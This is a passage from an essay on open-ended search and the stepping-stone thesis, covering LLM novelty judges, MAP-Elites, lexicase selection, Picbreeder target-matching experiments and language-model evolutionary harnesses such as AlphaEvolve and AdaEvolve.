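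*OMNI* (2023) applies the idea to choosing tasks for a learning agent. Researchers can test whether an agent can learn a task, but they have had no way to measure whether the task is worth learning. The paper argues that words such as "interesting" and "worthwhile" are hard to define, but that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing has learned what people mean by them. The system therefore uses such a model to judge which tasks are worth learning.

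In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model also invents the tasks and writes the code for their simulated environments. It cannot read the whole archive at once, so it works from a small batch of related earlier tasks. A model then compares each new task with a fixed number of the most similar tasks in the archive and judges whether the new one is interestingly different. The argument for this second check is that models are often better at judging good solutions than at producing them.

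In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) use a similar filter while evolving a population of language models alongside the tasks that test them. Their program turns each task description into a list of numbers, retrieves the three closest tasks from the archive, and asks a judge model whether the new task differs enough from them. Distance still determines which three tasks the judge compares with the new one, so the judge can't detect a duplicate that isn't among them.

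The results don't isolate the judge's contribution because the experiment tested the whole system at once. Sets of eight evolved models answered 2.04% more benchmark questions between them, averaged over four model families, than one ordinary model did in eight attempts. Most of that gain comes from a single family.

A judge of this kind is an objective in the sense of a quantity, because the program keeps what the model rates highly. It is also a learned objective, since the ratings come from patterns in human writing. Lehman and Stanley defend the novelty score on the grounds that it shifts with everything the search has done. That defence applies only partly to the judge, because the archive it uses keeps growing but its criteria stay the same until somebody changes the model or the prompt.

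Whether novelty can be a deceptive objective depends on the purpose of the search. If the operators only want a varied stock of tasks, the judge that selects the tasks can be wrong, but it can't lead them away from a further goal because they have none. If they hope the stock will lead to a much more capable system, the judge can mislead them in the ordinary way, by rejecting a dull task whose descendants would have mattered. The stepping-stone thesis predicts this, because the value of a stepping stone often becomes clear only after something has been built on it. A search may also drift towards whatever the judge overrates, as happened in some experiments with evolved images.

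*OMNI-EPIC* compares its procedure to human research, where people check the literature and publish an idea if it is interestingly new. The comparison is apt, but human reviewers also reject ideas that later prove important. Still, the model was trained on text about many unpromising ideas that later succeeded, so it may be able to identify similar ones, which a distance measure cannot do.

It is harder to find stepping stones that the judge wrongly rejected than trivial tasks that it wrongly admitted. An admitted task stays in the archive where anyone can see it, but when a stepping stone is rejected, whatever would have come from it never appears. Operators could estimate the loss by admitting a random share of the rejected tasks anyway and checking whether agents trained on those tasks' descendants do better on tests that the judge had no part in choosing.

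## Can a search keep its goal and still save its stepping stones?

Goal-directed search failed in the hard maze because it ranked every controller on one scale, so a controller on the true route had to outscore those in the dead end to survive. Abandoning the goal removes that competition. A search might also remove it while keeping the goal, by changing which candidates compete with each other or how it combines their results into a score.

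The obvious compromise is to combine novelty and fitness into one score, as Cuccu and Gomez did. Meyerson and Miikkulainen warn that such combinations may not preserve novelty search's ability to discover stepping stones. The search still ranks candidates by one score, so a candidate on the true route can lose to one in the dead end if the experimenter weights fitness too heavily.

### One champion per cell

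Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe an algorithm called MAP-Elites that sorts candidates into a grid. The user picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features that should vary, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells, one for each combination. The algorithm then works as follows:

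1. The program generates some random candidates, measures their performance and features, and puts each one in the matching cell. If two land in the same cell, only the better one stays.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
3. It measures the copy's performance and finds the cell that matches the copy's features.
4. If that cell is empty, or its occupant performs worse, the copy takes the cell and the program discards any previous occupant.
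5. It goes back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

A slow, heavy robot therefore never competes with a fast, light one. The random choice in step 2 matters just as much, because it gives the worst performer in the grid the same chance of having offspring as the best.

In the four-bit trap, 0000 scores 3, 0111 scores 0 and 1111 scores 4. Suppose the grid has five cells, one for each possible number of ones, and the program starts from 0000 and flips one bit at a time. The first copy has a single one and scores only 2, but the program keeps it because its cell is empty. It keeps the first strings with two and three ones for the same reason, and eventually a copy of the string with three ones becomes 1111. This takes about 26 copies on average, while random guessing would take 16 because the problem is so small. The example is meant only to show how the search crosses the low scores.

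MAP-Elites depends on the behaviour characterisation as much as novelty search does, because the wrong grid doesn't protect stepping stones. If the only feature were the first bit, there would be two cells, and the search would get stuck with 0000 in one and 1000 in the other. Changing 1000 to 1100 lowers the score from 2 to 1, and since both strings belong in the same cell, the program throws 1100 away.

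Researchers call this family of algorithms "quality diversity" because it looks for many different kinds of candidate and the best of each kind. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* compares the cells to ecological niches, where members of a species compete with each other but not directly with species in other niches.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether both halves of the image contained a target pattern. Their grid sorted the networks by connection cost and modularity. In 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for correct answers, even judging by only the best network from each run. Mouret and Clune called their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments, so this result calls for some caution. The method still became popular,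 and others have since used it on Picbreeder's images and in harnesses for language models.

### Local competition and Go-Explore

Lehman and Stanley had proposed a similar idea in 2011, called novelty search with local competition. It gives each candidate one score for novelty and another for how well it performs against the 15 candidates that behave most like it. They reasoned that if all kinds of creature compete with each other on speed, the slower kinds disappear before anyone finds out how fast they could become. Mouret and Clune report that a single run of this algorithm produced many different types of high-performing creature, whereas researchers usually had to run an evolutionary algorithm several times to get such variety. But MAP-Elites did better in their neural network test.

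Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues developed for video games with rare rewards, keeps an archive of situations an agent has reached. The program picks a stored situation and returns the agent to it before trying new moves. It adds any new kind of situation to the archive, and replaces an old entry if it finds a better way to reach it. An agent that always starts from the beginning often fails to get back to a promising place, and returning first removes that problem.

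### Do varied ancestors help?

An archive of odd candidates is only useful if good candidates descend from them. Mouret and Clune found that most of the champions in their grid had parents from nearby cells. But when they traced the full ancestry of four randomly chosen champions, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid, though four lineages are too few to be strong evidence that this is typical.

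In *MAP-Elites Enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2021) studied this question by running three algorithms 30 times each. They evolved simulated robots made of up to 20 modules, some rigid and some with a moving joint, and scored each robot by how far it got from its starting point. Bodies and control systems are hard to improve together because adding a module can ruin a way of moving that used to work. The first algorithm selected for distance alone. The second also had objectives for variety of bodies. The third, MAP-Elites, used a grid that sorted the robots by their numbers of rigid and jointed modules.

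MAP-Elites produced the best robots, and their ancestors covered more body types than the other robots' ancestors did. The algorithm with extra objectives for variety also found a fairly wide range of bodies, but its robots mostly came from ancestors with similar bodies. So a search can collect unusual candidates without building much on them.

Nordmoen and colleagues then moved the final populations to two harder terrains and let evolution continue for another 50,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites did best again. But when they started the other two algorithms from the varied archive of bodies that MAP-Elites had built, all three performed about equally well, even the one that selected only for distance. I find this more convincing than the ancestry data, because it separates the effect of the stored candidates from the effect of the method that later bred from them.

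The same team's 2020 study had found no measurable difference between the three algorithms. The team credits the change to a curiosity score, which made MAP-Elites favour parents whose earlier offspring had entered the archive. So the grid alone had not been enough on their computing budget. They also report that the variety and quality of a robot's ancestors accounted for about 91% of the variation in the best distance. But they measured quality by adding up the ancestors' distances, so some of that relationship is expected.

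In *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025) looked for stepping stones by representing searches as networks. *Search Trajectories Illuminated* (Ochoa, 2024) shows an early version of the set-up, in which each node is a position where a robot ended up in a maze and each link runs from an ancestor to its offspring. The 2025 paper's measure of a stepping stone draws on betweenness centrality, which is high for a node if many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through it. Nadizar and colleagues found clearer evidence of stepping stones in MAP-Elites than in a genetic algorithm, particularly with "direct" and "local" representations, where, roughly, a small change to a controller makes a small change to its behaviour. However, a node with high centrality may not be essential, because the search might have found another route without it. Deleting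 the node and rerunning the search would test this.

*Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) treats the archive as a store of parts and swaps individual genes between champions. On three simulated walking and running tasks, this helped most in the later stages, after the archive had accumulated useful building blocks.

### Splitting the goal instead

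Most of these experiments compare MAP-Elites with a search that uses a single total score. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (Boldi and Spector, 2023) argues that this comparison is unfair because the total discards information that MAP-Elites keeps. The paper makes the same complaint about the modular robots, saying that the rival algorithm received only combined information about variety. This is only partly right, because the rival had a separate objective for each type of module, although each objective averaged a robot's difference from the whole population.

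The fairer rival, in their view, is a search that splits the goal into subgoals and selects on them separately. Lexicase selection, which Spector introduced in 2012, does this without ever calculating a total. It suits problems where each candidate has many scores, such as a computer program that has to pass a hundred tests. To choose one parent, it does the following:

1. It starts with the whole population and shuffles the subgoals into a random order.
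2. It keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first subgoal.
3. From those, it keeps only the best on the next subgoal, and so on down the list.
4. It stops when one candidate is left. If the subgoals run out first, it picks one of the remaining candidates at random.

The program reshuffles the subgoals before selecting each parent. A candidate that beats all others on one subgoal therefore becomes a parent whenever that subgoal comes first, however badly it does on the rest. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (Jundt and Helmuth, 2019) calls such candidates specialists.

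In the 40-bit trap, which adds up the scores of ten four-bit blocks, a string can have a finished block and still have a low total. Suppose 499 of the 500 strings in a population are all zeros. Each scores 3 on every block, for a total of 30. The remaining string has 1111 in its first block and 0110 in the other nine, for a total of 4 + 9 = 13. A search that ranks strings by their total will discard it, even though it is the only string with a finished block. Lexicase selection picks it whenever the first block comes up first, which happens one time in ten, so it would fill about 50 of the next 500 parent slots.

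But splitting the score doesn't help the search find 1111. The string 0111 still scores 0 on its own block, and no other subgoal rewards it. Lexicase selection protects a solved part from bad scores elsewhere, but it can't remove deception within a part.

### Lexicase selection against MAP-Elites

In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) compared the two methods on a chess puzzle and a maze, giving both the same number of evaluations and running each ten times. In the puzzle, a knight has to visit every square of a chessboard exactly once, and the score is the number of squares it visits before breaking a rule. The score is deceptive because a tour that misses one square can be very different from a complete one. Boldi and his colleagues split the goal by dividing the board into 4, 16 or 64 equal regions and counting the squares visited in each. The regional scores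 add up to the original score, so the overall goal stays the same.

They treated the maze the same way. The robot earned a reward at each step for getting closer to the goal, and they credited it to the region the robot was in.

With 16 or 64 regions, lexicase selection found longer knight's tours than MAP-Elites. In the deceptive maze, every method reached the goal except the version with a single total score, and lexicase selection got there faster than MAP-Elites. Lexicase selection also did better on QD-score, the sum of the scores of all the champions in the grid, even though MAP-Elites is designed to raise that sum and lexicase selection doesn't use the grid.

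The results are less clear when the task isn't deceptive. In another version of the maze, the aim was to reach as many places as possible while using little energy, and a robot could get the top score by standing still. According to the paper's abstract, quality diversity methods generally explore better on tasks of this kind, but in this maze lexicase selection with 64 regions beat MAP-Elites on QD-score. Boldi and colleagues conclude that exploration on such tasks depends on how the experimenter splits the goal, and that the search may explore poorly if the split is unrelated to the features of interest.

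Splitting the goal by region also weakens the claim in the paper's title. A robot that enters a region no other robot has reached, and makes some progress there, immediately becomes the best on that region's subgoal. This rewards something close to novelty, and it uses the same position information that MAP-Elites uses for its grid. A good reply in the paper is that splitting each run into time slices, which contain no information about where the robot is, worked about as well in the deceptive maze.

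The knight's tour problem may have put MAP-Elites at a disadvantage. Its grid sorted tours by the square where the knight finished, and every method filled all the cells throughout. Two tours can end on the same square and have little else in common, but the grid keeps only one of them. Sorting by a better feature might have narrowed the gap. No other team seems to have repeated the comparison, and ten runs against one basic version of MAP-Elites are not enough to show that splitting objectives is better in general.

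### What a total leaves out

Other experiments support the narrower claim that adding scores together loses useful information. In *An Exploration of Exploration*, Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2021) gave lexicase selection and tournament selection the same scores. Tournament selection takes a few random candidates and breeds from the one with the best total. Each candidate was a list of 100 numbers, and the position of the largest number determined which of 100 slopes the candidate was climbing. All the slopes were equally steep but ended at different heights, so a search could find the highest only by following many of them. Lexicase selection explored better than tournament selection. It came close to perfect solutions when there were few slopes, but got steadily worse as the number of slopes increased.

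Jundt and Helmuth compared methods on beginner programming exercises, each with at least 100 tests. Lexicase selection consistently beat both tournament selection and novelty search. Novelty search solved only two of the nine problems they tried it on. With so many tests, a program's output can be new and wrong in a huge number of ways.

Novelty still helped when Jundt and Helmuth added it to lexicase selection. They gave each program a novelty score on every test, and lexicase selection used these and the ordinary scores together in random order. The hybrid did about as well as lexicase selection alone after 300 generations, and significantly better in runs of up to 1,000. But Hernandez and colleagues found that the same kind of addition could make exploration worse on their slopes, so it doesn't reliably help.

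There may also be simpler ways to keep the information. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, evolved formulas to fit sets of data and judged each generation on a random tenth of the training examples. With this change, tournament selection performed about as well as a version of lexicase selection designed for such problems, ran much faster, and kept a more varied population than it had before. This fits the point about totals. With 70 training examples, each total covers only seven, and those seven change each generation, so a formula that handles a few examples unusually well is sometimes selected. The study does undermine the idea that selection has to treat every subgoal separately.

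Boldi and colleagues end their paper by changing Lehman and Stanley's riddle about abandoning one's highest goals to "you must be willing to decompose them". They have a strong case in mazes. MAP-Elites and lexicase selection both reached the goal of a deceptive maze while using that goal to score candidates. This counts against the strong form of the stepping-stone thesis on the kind of problem where its defenders have their best evidence. The weak form still holds, since the search that scored candidates by a single total failed.

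Like any objective function, a subgoal must specify whether higher or lower values are better, and this is easy to get wrong. In Boldi and Spector's maze example, distance travelled counts slightly against a robot, yet they expect selection to favour one that has travelled far. Selection would do that only if distance counted in the robot's favour.

Candidates also need to earn partial credit. If every early attempt scores zero on the whole goal and on each of its parts, shuffling the parts makes no difference. Someone in 1750 could have divided "build a computing machine" into adding, storing numbers and printing results, and kept the best device for each, but a vacuum tube would have scored zero on all of those subgoals.

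## Why did Picbreeder's images resist being found again on purpose?

Researchers built mazes and bit strings as puzzles to test search algorithms. Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures with no common goal, looks more like invention, because its users produced thousands of pictures that nobody had planned. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley later made six of those pictures into targets and ran the site's own algorithm to find them again. It never found three of them, and it found a fourth only once in 20 attempts. Woolley and Stanley blamed the failure on using the pictures as objectives, but their experiment also changed other things, and later attempts at the same task did better while keeping the target.

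### How users bred a picture

A small network draws each Picbreeder picture point by point. It takes a point's x and y coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns the point's brightness, plus its hue and saturation if the picture is in colour. Researchers call it a compositional pattern-producing network because it is composed of simple functions, which in Picbreeder are sine, cosine, Gaussian, sigmoid and identity.

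These functions favour regular patterns. Mouret (2020) explains in *Evolving the Behavior of Machines* that a picture is symmetrical if its function gives the same value at x and −x, and it repeats if the function is periodic. A Gaussian node computes something like exp(−x²), which is about 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Any later node that uses only this value also gives the same output on the left and the right, so a network can produce a pair of matching eyes without encoding each one separately.

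*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a site where a user who started from scratch saw 15 pictures drawn by small random networks. She picked the ones she liked, and the program replaced the whole set with 15 altered offspring of her choices. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, altered the networks, and the pictures could become more detailed as their networks grew. She could keep choosing for as long as she liked and then publish a picture on the site.

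The users' choices mattered. When Secretan and colleagues let a program choose parents at random for about as many generations, the pictures had some structure but didn't look like anything familiar.

Breeding pictures is tiring, and one person usually gives up after 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder therefore let any user branch from a published picture, which meant continuing to breed from it without changing the original. By August 2010, three years after opening, the site had over 7,500 published pictures, and 88.1% of them had branched from an earlier one. The average picture had gone through 20 generations in its final session but 151 in its whole ancestry.

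Individual users sometimes had a goal in mind, even though the site had none. Ten people published more than half of the top-rated pictures, and one person published over 2,500 pictures in total.

### The ancestors of the Skull and the Eye

The best-known Picbreeder picture is a grey skull that took 74 generations and more than one user to breed. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) traces its lineage. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and nothing about them suggests a skull. Users kept these images because they liked them. A single user bred another picture, the Eye, in 12 generations, and roughly the first seven look nothing like an eye.

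Stanley tells a similar story about a car he bred from an alien face. Someone else had published the face, and he says he would never have picked it if he had been looking for a car.

Stories like these are easy to pick out afterwards, so statistics for the whole site are better evidence. Users could rate each other's pictures, and Secretan and colleagues counted a picture as top-rated if it had at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents. But top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for the average picture, and Secretan and colleagues took this as a reason to keep promoting popular pictures.

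But popular pictures also got more attention. An average of 1.09 users branched from each top-rated picture, compared with 0.27 for pictures in general. This fourfold difference is about the same as the difference in successful children. So a high rating may have been very little help in predicting how good a picture's descendants would be, except that more people would try to produce some. This is what the weak form of the stepping-stone thesis predicts, although a rating measured how much people liked a picture, not how close it was to a goal.

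### Six pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley kept Picbreeder's networks and its mutation code but replaced the user with a fitness function. They raised the population from 15 to 150. They ran the search 20 times for each of six target pictures, with up to 30,000 generations per run.

The fitness function compared a candidate with the target at 128 × 128 points. At each point it used the brightness and the change in brightness from neighbouring points. If c is the candidate's value for one of these features and t is the target's, the degree of difference is

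d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

The program averaged d over all the features to get an error, err, and then calculated

fitness = 1 − err²

A mismatch of 0.1 in a feature gives a d of 0.39, and a mismatch of 0.5 gives 0.92. The measure therefore penalizes small errors heavily but differs little between a bad match and a terrible one. Woolley and Stanley counted a run as successful if its fitness rose above 0.75, which means an average d below 0.5. They chose this threshold partly by looking at the pictures that passed it.

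| Target | Runs solved, of 20 | Mean generations to a solution | Generations on Picbreeder | Mean connections in the solution | Connections on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

Woolley and Stanley say the failures begin at a certain level of complexity, and that a score gets worse at identifying useful stepping stones as the objective becomes more ambitious. The Warp doesn't fit this well, because it took only five generations on Picbreeder and has fewer connections than the Eye, yet all 20 runs missed it. Difficulty doesn't rise steadily across the six pictures, and six are too few to show how it grows with distance.

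The figures of 74 and 30,000 generations also measure different things. The 74 generations are the length of one successful lineage, while the 30,000 are the full length of a search, including everything that led nowhere. A better comparison would count all the pictures users saw and all those the search evaluated. The site's published pictures came from over 140,000 generations of 15 pictures each, or about 2.1 million pictures. A single automated run evaluated up to 4.5 million, and 20 runs evaluated up to 90 million. The figure for users leaves out abandoned sessions, but the targeted search almost certainly still covered far more pictures than the users did, without finding the Skull.

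### Why were the networks the wrong size?

The successful runs worried Woolley and Stanley more than the failures did. The networks that matched the Crescent had nearly four times as many connections as the original, and those that matched the Simple target had more than four times as many. They argue that scoring images by resemblance to the target rewards small local repairs, each of which adds a little to the network, until the search has patched together the right picture inefficiently. In the one run that found the Eye, the intermediate pictures already looked like the target, but the run still took thousands of generations.

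The Simple target is a problem for this explanation. It was a randomly generated first-generation picture, drawn by a network with five connections and one hidden node, the structure every Picbreeder network started with. It had no ancestors for the search to discard. When Woolley and Stanley gave the search the correct network and let it adjust only the five connection weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, in 353 generations on average. When the search could also add structure, six runs failed and the others took about ten times as long. The difficulty here seems to come from the growth of the network rather than from an unrewarded stepping stone.

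The final networks were also about the same size whatever the target. Woolley and Stanley give sizes for half of the runs. Networks evolved toward the Simple target ended with 20 to 27 connections, and those evolved toward the Skull ended with 22 to 29. The original networks had 5 and 57 connections, respectively. If patching had caused the growth, the Skull should have needed many more patches than the Simple target. Something about the automated set-up seems to have held the networks at a size too large for the first picture and too small for the second. However, Woolley and Stanley reported that moderate changes to NEAT's settings gave similar results.

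### One skull among 7,500 pictures

Woolley and Stanley mainly infer that the algorithm cannot be at fault, because it had already produced all six pictures, so the fault must lie in making them objectives. This overlooks that they chose the six from pictures Picbreeder's users had already found, so the untargeted search had succeeded on all six before the experiment began.

A fair comparison would also rerun the untargeted search and count how often it found the same six pictures. Suppose, for illustration, that a site like Picbreeder is equally likely to find any of a million good pictures and finds 7,500 of them in each run. The chance that a second run would include the Skull is then 0.75%. Twenty reruns would find it 0.15 times on average, so the most likely result would be zero out of 20, the same as the targeted search achieved. The real number of good pictures is unknown but probably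 very large.

Woolley and Stanley anticipate the complaint that NEAT found the Skull only once. They reply that Picbreeder's real result may be not any single picture but its steady supply of interesting ones, such as the car, the dolphin, the apple and the penguin. They also argue that finding something once is enough, since nature has never evolved the same organism twice in separate lineages either.

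That is a sensible way to judge a website for making pictures, but it abandons the comparison the experiment was designed to make. If any interesting picture counts as a success for the users, the targeted runs should be judged the same way, and Woolley and Stanley don't report how many interesting pictures were among the millions those runs discarded. Their reply supports the claim that people who drop a goal may find something good, but not the claim that they are more likely to reach the goal they dropped.

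"Face" and "Eye" were among the ten most common tags on Picbreeder, so a rerun of the site would probably produce faces and eyes again, though not the same ones. Matching a particular eye point by point is a much stricter test than finding an eye. Some of the tagged pictures are related, so they aren't all independent discoveries.

Woolley and Stanley also say that people who set out to breed a flower or a butterfly usually fail, while novices with no expectations often find something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. This comes closer to the comparison needed, since both groups are human and use the same site. But they report this from practical experience, without counts, and finding something appealing is easier than finding a flower.

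### Was the similarity measure to blame?

Another objection is that the fitness function compares pictures badly. It compares them point by point, so it would give a good skull a lower score for being slightly off-centre.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity to the target would have made the search worse. The early ancestors of the Eye don't look like an eye, so a measure that detects eyes more accurately would give them lower scores. In their view, no method of comparing images can reward stepping stones that don't resemble the target.

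The answer is convincing for measures of overall likeness, but it is too broad, because some measures use information from the target without comparing whole pictures. The Skull is nearly symmetrical, for example, so a score could give partial credit to any symmetrical picture, even one that looked more like a dish. Woolley and Stanley tested only one measure. They also didn't report how the Skull's real ancestors scored on it, although that would have been the most direct test of whether the measure was deceptive.

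Besides introducing a target, the experiment replaced human judges with a formula and removed the collection of published pictures. On Picbreeder, a dull picture stayed available for years in case somebody wanted to branch from it. An automated run kept only its current population, so a lineage that scored badly for long enough died out.

Woolley and Stanley address the first change by saying that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch, so human insight can't explain the original success. That's probably true, but a person with no target would almost never arrive at the same Skull either. The second change is easier to test, because an automated search can have both an archive and a target.

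### Keeping the target and adding an archive

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) ran that test in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, a two-page conference paper. They again tried to match pictures that users had evolved, but with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of only the best overall. They report that it "far outperforms" objective-based search.

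The archive sorted pictures by two features. Mouret labels them genome complexity and image complexity in his lecture slides, *Quality diversity*. Neither feature measures whether a picture looks like a skull or a butterfly. A simple picture from a small network could therefore survive without competing against a detailed one that matched the target better.

This result casts some doubt on Woolley and Stanley's conclusion that making the pictures into objectives stopped the search from finding them properly. Gaier and his co-authors still aimed for a particular picture and measured how well each candidate matched it. Their success suggests that the original search failed because it made every candidate compete on that one measure. This agrees with the maze results for MAP-Elites.

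### Reaching the Skull by gradient descent

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, reproduced the Skull without an archive. They trained a network by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It works out which small change to each connection weight would reduce the error, then adjusts all the weights together.

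The training data were the Skull's colour values at every point. Starting from random weights, the network learned to draw a skull that looks identical to the original by reducing the mismatch with the target. Woolley and Stanley had tried roughly the same approach in 20 searches, all of which failed.

Whether the score misleads a search depends on which moves are available, as with the four-bit trap. NEAT makes random changes to a network and keeps the ones that score well. Gradient descent calculates how to adjust every weight at once to improve the score, so it can make progress where a random change would nearly always lower the score.

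The training did have some help from Picbreeder, because Kumar and colleagues took the layout of their network from the evolved Skull. They converted it into regular layers without changing what it computed, and gradient descent failed when they skipped this conversion. The training didn't depend on Picbreeder's special mix of functions, though, since they got similar results in networks that used only the ReLU, a standard function in deep learning.

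It also had the complete target picture to copy, which supplied an error for every point. That is far more guidance than a maze robot gets from its distance to the goal. So the experiment weakens the claim that the Skull cannot be reached by aiming at it, but provides little evidence about goals that people can describe only in general terms.

### The same picture from a different network

Kumar and colleagues were more interested in how the two networks drew the Skull. Every node in such a network responds to each point of the picture, so its activity can be displayed as an image. These images show how the drawing builds up from one layer to the next.

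In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the later layers. Particular nodes correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry doesn't appear until the final layer, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of patterns that mostly look nothing like a skull.

The paper calls the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores what should be one piece of knowledge, such as the shape of both sides of a face, in several disconnected places. It is entangled because features that ought to be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network stores each regularity once and independent features don't affect each other.

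Kumar and colleagues tested whether the difference mattered by varying one connection weight at a time and watching how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture with no recognisable pattern. They chose published examples that were typical but showed both networks at their best, and released the full set so others could check.

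The trained network might have an orderly representation that is spread across combinations of nodes and so isn't visible node by node. To check, Kumar and colleagues looked for such combinations and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained one still showed signs of disorder. They found the same contrast in two other pictures.

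These findings revive part of Woolley and Stanley's argument about size. A search aimed directly at a target may reach it but produce something that is hard to build on. The two networks' pictures of the Skull look the same, but if a user tried to breed a different face from them, the Picbreeder network would give her plausible variations to choose from, while the trained network would mostly give her damaged skulls.

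It is less clear that the absence of a goal produced the better network. The Picbreeder network began with five connections and grew gradually, whereas the trained one started at full size with random weights. Human selection may also have favoured well-organised networks directly. When a network's offspring are mostly noise, users find nothing worth picking, so its lineage tends to end. Examining the internal structure of Woolley and Stanley's successful Crescent networks could help separate these explanations, because those networks also started small but grew towards a target.

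Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better than conventional training. They expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured representations too when given a single fixed objective, and they think gradient descent might avoid the problem if researchers used it to look for novelty.

They are bolder about large language models, which they suspect have the same flaw. Their first example is GPT-3, from 2020, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials but answered ten each time when asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as a sign that the model used different machinery to count different things. That may be true, but a wrong answer doesn't show what is happening inside a network. They also say that such errors can disappear in larger models while the internal disorder remains, so correct answers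 can't count against their hypothesis. Testing it would require looking inside the models, which is much harder than looking inside a network that draws a skull.

### Replacing the users

The 2011 experiment was not compared with a second run of Picbreeder that had no target, and neither retest added that comparison. People work too slowly and get bored too easily to repeat three years of browsing as a control.

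Researchers have recently rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which process both images and text, replacing its human users. The models choose which pictures to breed and publish, and they can branch from each other's work. In one version, each model has its own personality trait so that they don't all make the same choices. Some of them look for familiar objects, which is a loose goal that doesn't specify a particular picture.

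Models don have the same taste as people, so these runs can't show what another few hundred people would have found. But a researcher could repeat the runs many times on the same site with the same models, instructing the models to look for a skull in only half the runs, and have people count the skulls without knowing which runs had that instruction. Comparing the counts would test whether looking for a skull makes it harder to find one. Having people rate how interesting every picture is would separately test whether models without a target produce better pictures overall.

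## Do language-model discovery systems bear the argument out?

Unlike Picbreeder, a language-model search can restart from the same point as often as its operators' budget allows. Since 2023, such searches have found better solutions to problems in mathematics and computing, and most of them pursue a fixed score throughout. If the strong form of the stepping-stone thesis held for these problems, these searches should stall, and versions that protect odd, low-scoring candidates should overtake them. Researchers tested this on a large scale in 2026 and found that variety helped only sometimes. The best evidence for the thesis comes from coding agents that rewrite their own code, where an agent's score only weakly predicted how good its descendants would be.

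### A model, an evaluator and a harness

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, are the best-known systems of this kind, and OpenEvolve is an open-source program that follows AlphaEvolve closely. They suit problems where a computer can check how good an answer is. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, describe the loop that these systems share:

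1. The harness, which is the program around the language model, picks an earlier candidate to build on. The candidate is usually a piece of code.
2. The model receives that candidate, sometimes with a few others as examples, and writes altered versions of it.
3. An evaluator runs each version and gives it a score.
4. The harness stores the new versions with their scores and returns to step 1 until the budget runs out.

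This is the same evolutionary cycle, except that a language model makes the changes. NEAT altered its networks at random and relied on selection to choose among the results. A language model receives the parent, a description of the task and an instruction to write something better, so its changes are already biased towards the goal.

The stepping-stone thesis mainly concerns step 1. The greediest harness always builds on the highest-scoring candidate so far. A less greedy one might choose at random among the top ten, occasionally return to a low-scoring candidate, or run several populations in parallel. If the route to a great solution passes through candidates that score badly, the greediest harness should do worse than the less greedy ones.

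### A record reached by following the score

Circle packing is a standard test problem in this field. The task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best arrangement people had found scored 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.635. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports a system that reached 2.636 while optimizing the same fixed score throughout. The actual margin over AlphaEvolve is only about 0.0001, and two rival systems also reached 2.636, so there is probably little left to gain.

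A broader test, Frontier-CS, supports the same conclusion. It consists of 172 open-ended computer science problems whose best possible answers are unknown. A single call to GPT-5 earned an average score of 20.6. With 50 calls to the same model, OpenEvolve averaged 50.8 and AdaEvolve 61.3. Some of that gain must come from having 50 attempts instead of one, and the comparison doesn't include the best of 50 independent calls. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pursuing a score doesn't produce progress.

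The circle-packing runs also contain a good example of deception. In one run that *AdaEvolve* describes in detail, the score reached 2.5414 by the seventh iteration and then stopped rising. Other harnesses got stuck at the same score, which is presumably a local optimum. OpenEvolve finished at 2.541 in all three of its runs with Gemini 3 Pro, and its best run with GPT-5 ended there too.

AdaEvolve got unstuck because of a component that runs when progress stalls. In a separate call, it sends a language model the problem, the evaluator's code and the recent failures, and prompts it for a different approach. In this run, the resulting proposal was to pass the circles' positions to a standard numerical optimisation routine, and the next iteration scored 2.6095. When the developers switched this component off, the average over three runs fell from 2.629 to 2.521, the largest drop from removing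 any part of the system.

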